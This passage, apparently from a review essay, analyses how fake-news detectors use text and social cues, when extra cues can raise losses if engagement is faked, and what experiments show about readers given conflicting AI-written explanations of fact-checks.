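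On the mpox posts, where real engagement was available, the correlation was also 0.995. That is surprisingly high for a prediction from text, because engagement depends heavily on the size of the author's audience. A leak in the test may be a more likely explanation than an accurate model.

Neither estimate is a social cue, because neither uses any observation of how people responded to the post. Two posts with the same words get the same score, even if one reached a million people and the other reached nobody. An ideal reader of the text would learn nothing more about whether the post is true from such an estimate, or from the simulated reactions of Gu and colleagues. A good estimate could still help a platform decide which posts to check first. Sikosana and colleagues describe their score as an aid to setting priorities, not a measure of real engagement.

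### Whether more cues can hurt

It seems obvious that a detector should use every cue it can get. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower an ideally rational agent's expected utility, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains.

An extra cue cannot raise an ideal reasoner's average loss, because the reasoner can always act as if it had never seen the cue. Suppose reviewing a post means a loss of 1 and leaving a false post online means a loss of 5. If a post has a 15% chance of being false, the platform should leave it up, since the average loss is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, less than the loss from reviewing it. Now suppose a social cue divides such posts into two equal groups, with chances of 25% and 5%. The platform reviews the first group, for a loss of 1 per post, and leaves the second up, for an average loss of 0.25, so the overall average falls to 0.625. If the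 cue were worthless, both groups would stay at 15%, and the platform would leave them all up.

But suppose the people behind false posts buy approval, and the two groups' shares of false posts swap. A detector trained before the swap still sends the first group to reviewers, for a loss of 1, although only 5% of it is now false. It leaves the second group online, for a loss of 1.25. The average loss is 1.125, 50% more than if the platform had never used the cue.

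The theorem doesn't cover faked engagement. It requires that the agent's choices leave the facts unchanged, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings. Faked engagement is strategic because people buy likes expecting someone to count them. The theorem also uses the agent's own beliefs to calculate expected results. *When Ignorance is Bliss* uses the true probabilities instead and finds that ignoring information can then be the better policy. With more data, though, updating on the information does almost as well as ignoring it in the worst case and usually does much better. This is a reason to retrain detectors often rather than use fewer cues.

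Adding a second kind of cue can lower a trained model's accuracy even when nobody has faked the cues. Wang's text model did worse on LIAR when it was also given the speakers' records. When Mu and colleagues trained on the newest Weibo 16 posts and tested on the oldest, models using text and comments scored slightly below those using text alone. So a developer has to test whether each cue helps, both on later posts and when some of the cues are faked.

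### How people use the two kinds of explanation

Readers face the same problem as detectors when a platform explains its doubts about a post. Gong and colleagues studied this with claims from PolitiFact. GPT-4o wrote two separate explanations for each claim, a content explanation about the wording and a social explanation about the speaker and setting.

In one example, Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, correctly claimed that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. The content explanation criticised the absolute word "No" and the vague phrasing. The social explanation was that a governor at a news conference would know the rules and have good reason to be accurate. The two explanations conflicted in 58% of the pairs GPT-4o produced. That rate may be inflated, because the researchers had GPT-4o write the explanations separately after finding that it tended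 to make them agree when it wrote both together.

In Study 1, 213 people in the United States each judged eight COVID-19 claims:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy weighted by confidence | Usefulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 40.7% | Not asked |
| Content | 73.1% | 60.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 67.0% | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 85.1% | 82.8% | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 60.6% | 44.5% | 4.84 |

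Content and social explanations helped about equally. When the two were shown together and disagreed, they did not help significantly more than no explanation, yet people rated them more useful than a single explanation. A platform that relied on user ratings would therefore choose the less helpful design.

Study 2 had 231 participants from a different recruitment site and added political claims. People saw one explanation, made a judgement, then saw the other and judged again. The table shows their final accuracy:

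| Explanations, in order | COVID-19 | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content, then agreeing social | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Social, then agreeing content | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Content, then conflicting social | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| Social, then conflicting content | 35.4% | 22.2% |

People who saw conflicting explanations were much less accurate than people who saw none, and less accurate than chance. Gong and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that conflicting explanations do not significantly improve accuracy.

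The order of the two explanations made no significant difference to plain accuracy. It mattered only for COVID-19 claims, and only when accuracy was weighted by confidence. On that measure, agreeing pairs scored 51 points higher than conflicting ones when the social explanation came first, but only 8 points higher when the content explanation came first. Gong and colleagues suggest that a speaker's authority prompts a quick judgement that later information easily upsets, while an analysis of wording encourages more careful thought. The experiment did not test this idea.

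Order also can't explain the very low scores. In a conflicting pair, one explanation supports the right answer and the other supports the wrong one. If both groups judged the same claims, people who always followed the first explanation, or always the last, would average 50% correct across the two orders. The actual averages were about 33% for COVID-19 and 26% for politics. Something else must have pulled people towards the wrong answer, perhaps the claims themselves, if some true ones sounded false.

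### Whether the agreeing explanations were correct

If the agreeing explanations in Study 1 were nearly always correct, people could have reached 85% just by following them. The paper prints three agreeing pairs, all correct, but does not state whether the others were also correct.

The published mean of 85.06% and standard deviation of 5.02 points, from 41 people judging eight claims each, fit only one set of results. Thirty-three people got seven claims right and eight got six, so nobody got all eight. If they all judged the same claims, we would expect this pattern when seven pairs were correct, one was wrong, and nearly everyone followed them. A single very difficult claim could also produce it.

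A footnote makes the result look even more dependent on the choice of claims. In the larger pool from which the researchers drew their material, GPT-4o's final verdict was right for only 43.7% of claims with agreeing explanations, compared with 87.2% of those with conflicting ones. The reported overall accuracy of 67.5% fits the printed order of these two figures better than the reverse. Since 42% of the pairs agreed, the printed figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, while swapped figures would imply about 62%.

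Agreement therefore meant that GPT-4o was probably wrong. Someone who followed every agreeing pair in that pool would be right about 44% of the time, below the 57.7% that people managed without help.

Another possible reason for the gain is that the claims in the agreeing group were easier. Each claim had one pair of explanations, which either agreed or conflicted, so the two groups apparently judged different claims. The paper reports that people in every group seldom changed their initial answer after reading the explanations. If so, much of the difference between the groups must have existed before anyone read them. Each group's accuracy before and after reading would help to show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

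The results are also narrower than the term "social explanation" suggests. The explanations covered the speaker's name, job, party and PolitiFact record, and the setting of the claim, but had no data on likes, shares or spread. The political claims came from LIAR, whose speaker records can reveal part of the answer. Participants never saw the AI's verdict, but most real systems show one, which might lead people to ignore the explanations.

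### What to show when the cues conflict

The best argument for showing one explanation is that people use a correct one very well. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia. They reported accuracy separately for claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got right and wrong, which is the breakdown missing from the study by Gong and colleagues:

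| What people saw | ChatGPT's single explanation right | ChatGPT's single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |

A single explanation is the best choice when it is right and the worst when it is wrong. These figures imply a break-even point. If *a* is the share of explanations that are right, one explanation and two opposing arguments do equally well when

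87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) = 73*a* + 56(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 60%. Above that, showing one side leads to more correct judgements, and below it, showing both does. The exact figure is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5.

A later experiment fits this estimate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave people either two AI advisers who argued opposite sides of a COVID-19 claim or one adviser assigned a side at random. The single adviser was right about half the time, which is below the break-even point. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. People were also less overconfident after hearing both sides. But each judgement took about 11 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a post in their feed.

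Conflicting cues suggest that the detector may be wrong, which is a reason to show both. However, the opposing advisers in that experiment cited sources about the claim itself. The explanations about Cuomo's claim covered word choice and job title, so comparing them could not show who had the power to quarantine a city. That may be why hearing both sides helped in one experiment and not in the other.

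Gong and colleagues consider rewriting the explanation that contradicts the verdict so that the two explanations agree, but they warn that this could make the AI appear more confident than it should. Rewriting would be a bad idea, given how often GPT-4o was wrong when its explanations agreed. They also suggest telling people about a conflict before showing the explanations, which is safer.

Evidence is a better starting point than either kind of explanation. By Si and colleagues' figures, retrieved passages beat a single explanation unless the explanation is right more than about 70% of the time, and they beat opposing arguments in nearly all cases. However, passages take people 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. Adding an explanation to the evidence may discourage people from checking the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants used the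 documents to check the verdict less often when they also had an explanation.

For Cuomo's claim, a system should first show the state's quarantine rules, with the explanations available on request. If it can't find the rules, it should tell the reader that it found no direct evidence and that the speaker's position and the claim's wording support different verdicts. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) develops explanations of this type, which describe where a model's uncertainty comes from instead of justifying its verdict. If the platform knows a cue is fake, the system should not present it as evidence for or against the claim. For example, if someone has bought 10,000 likes for a post, the system should tell the reader that the likes were bought instead of presenting the post as popular.
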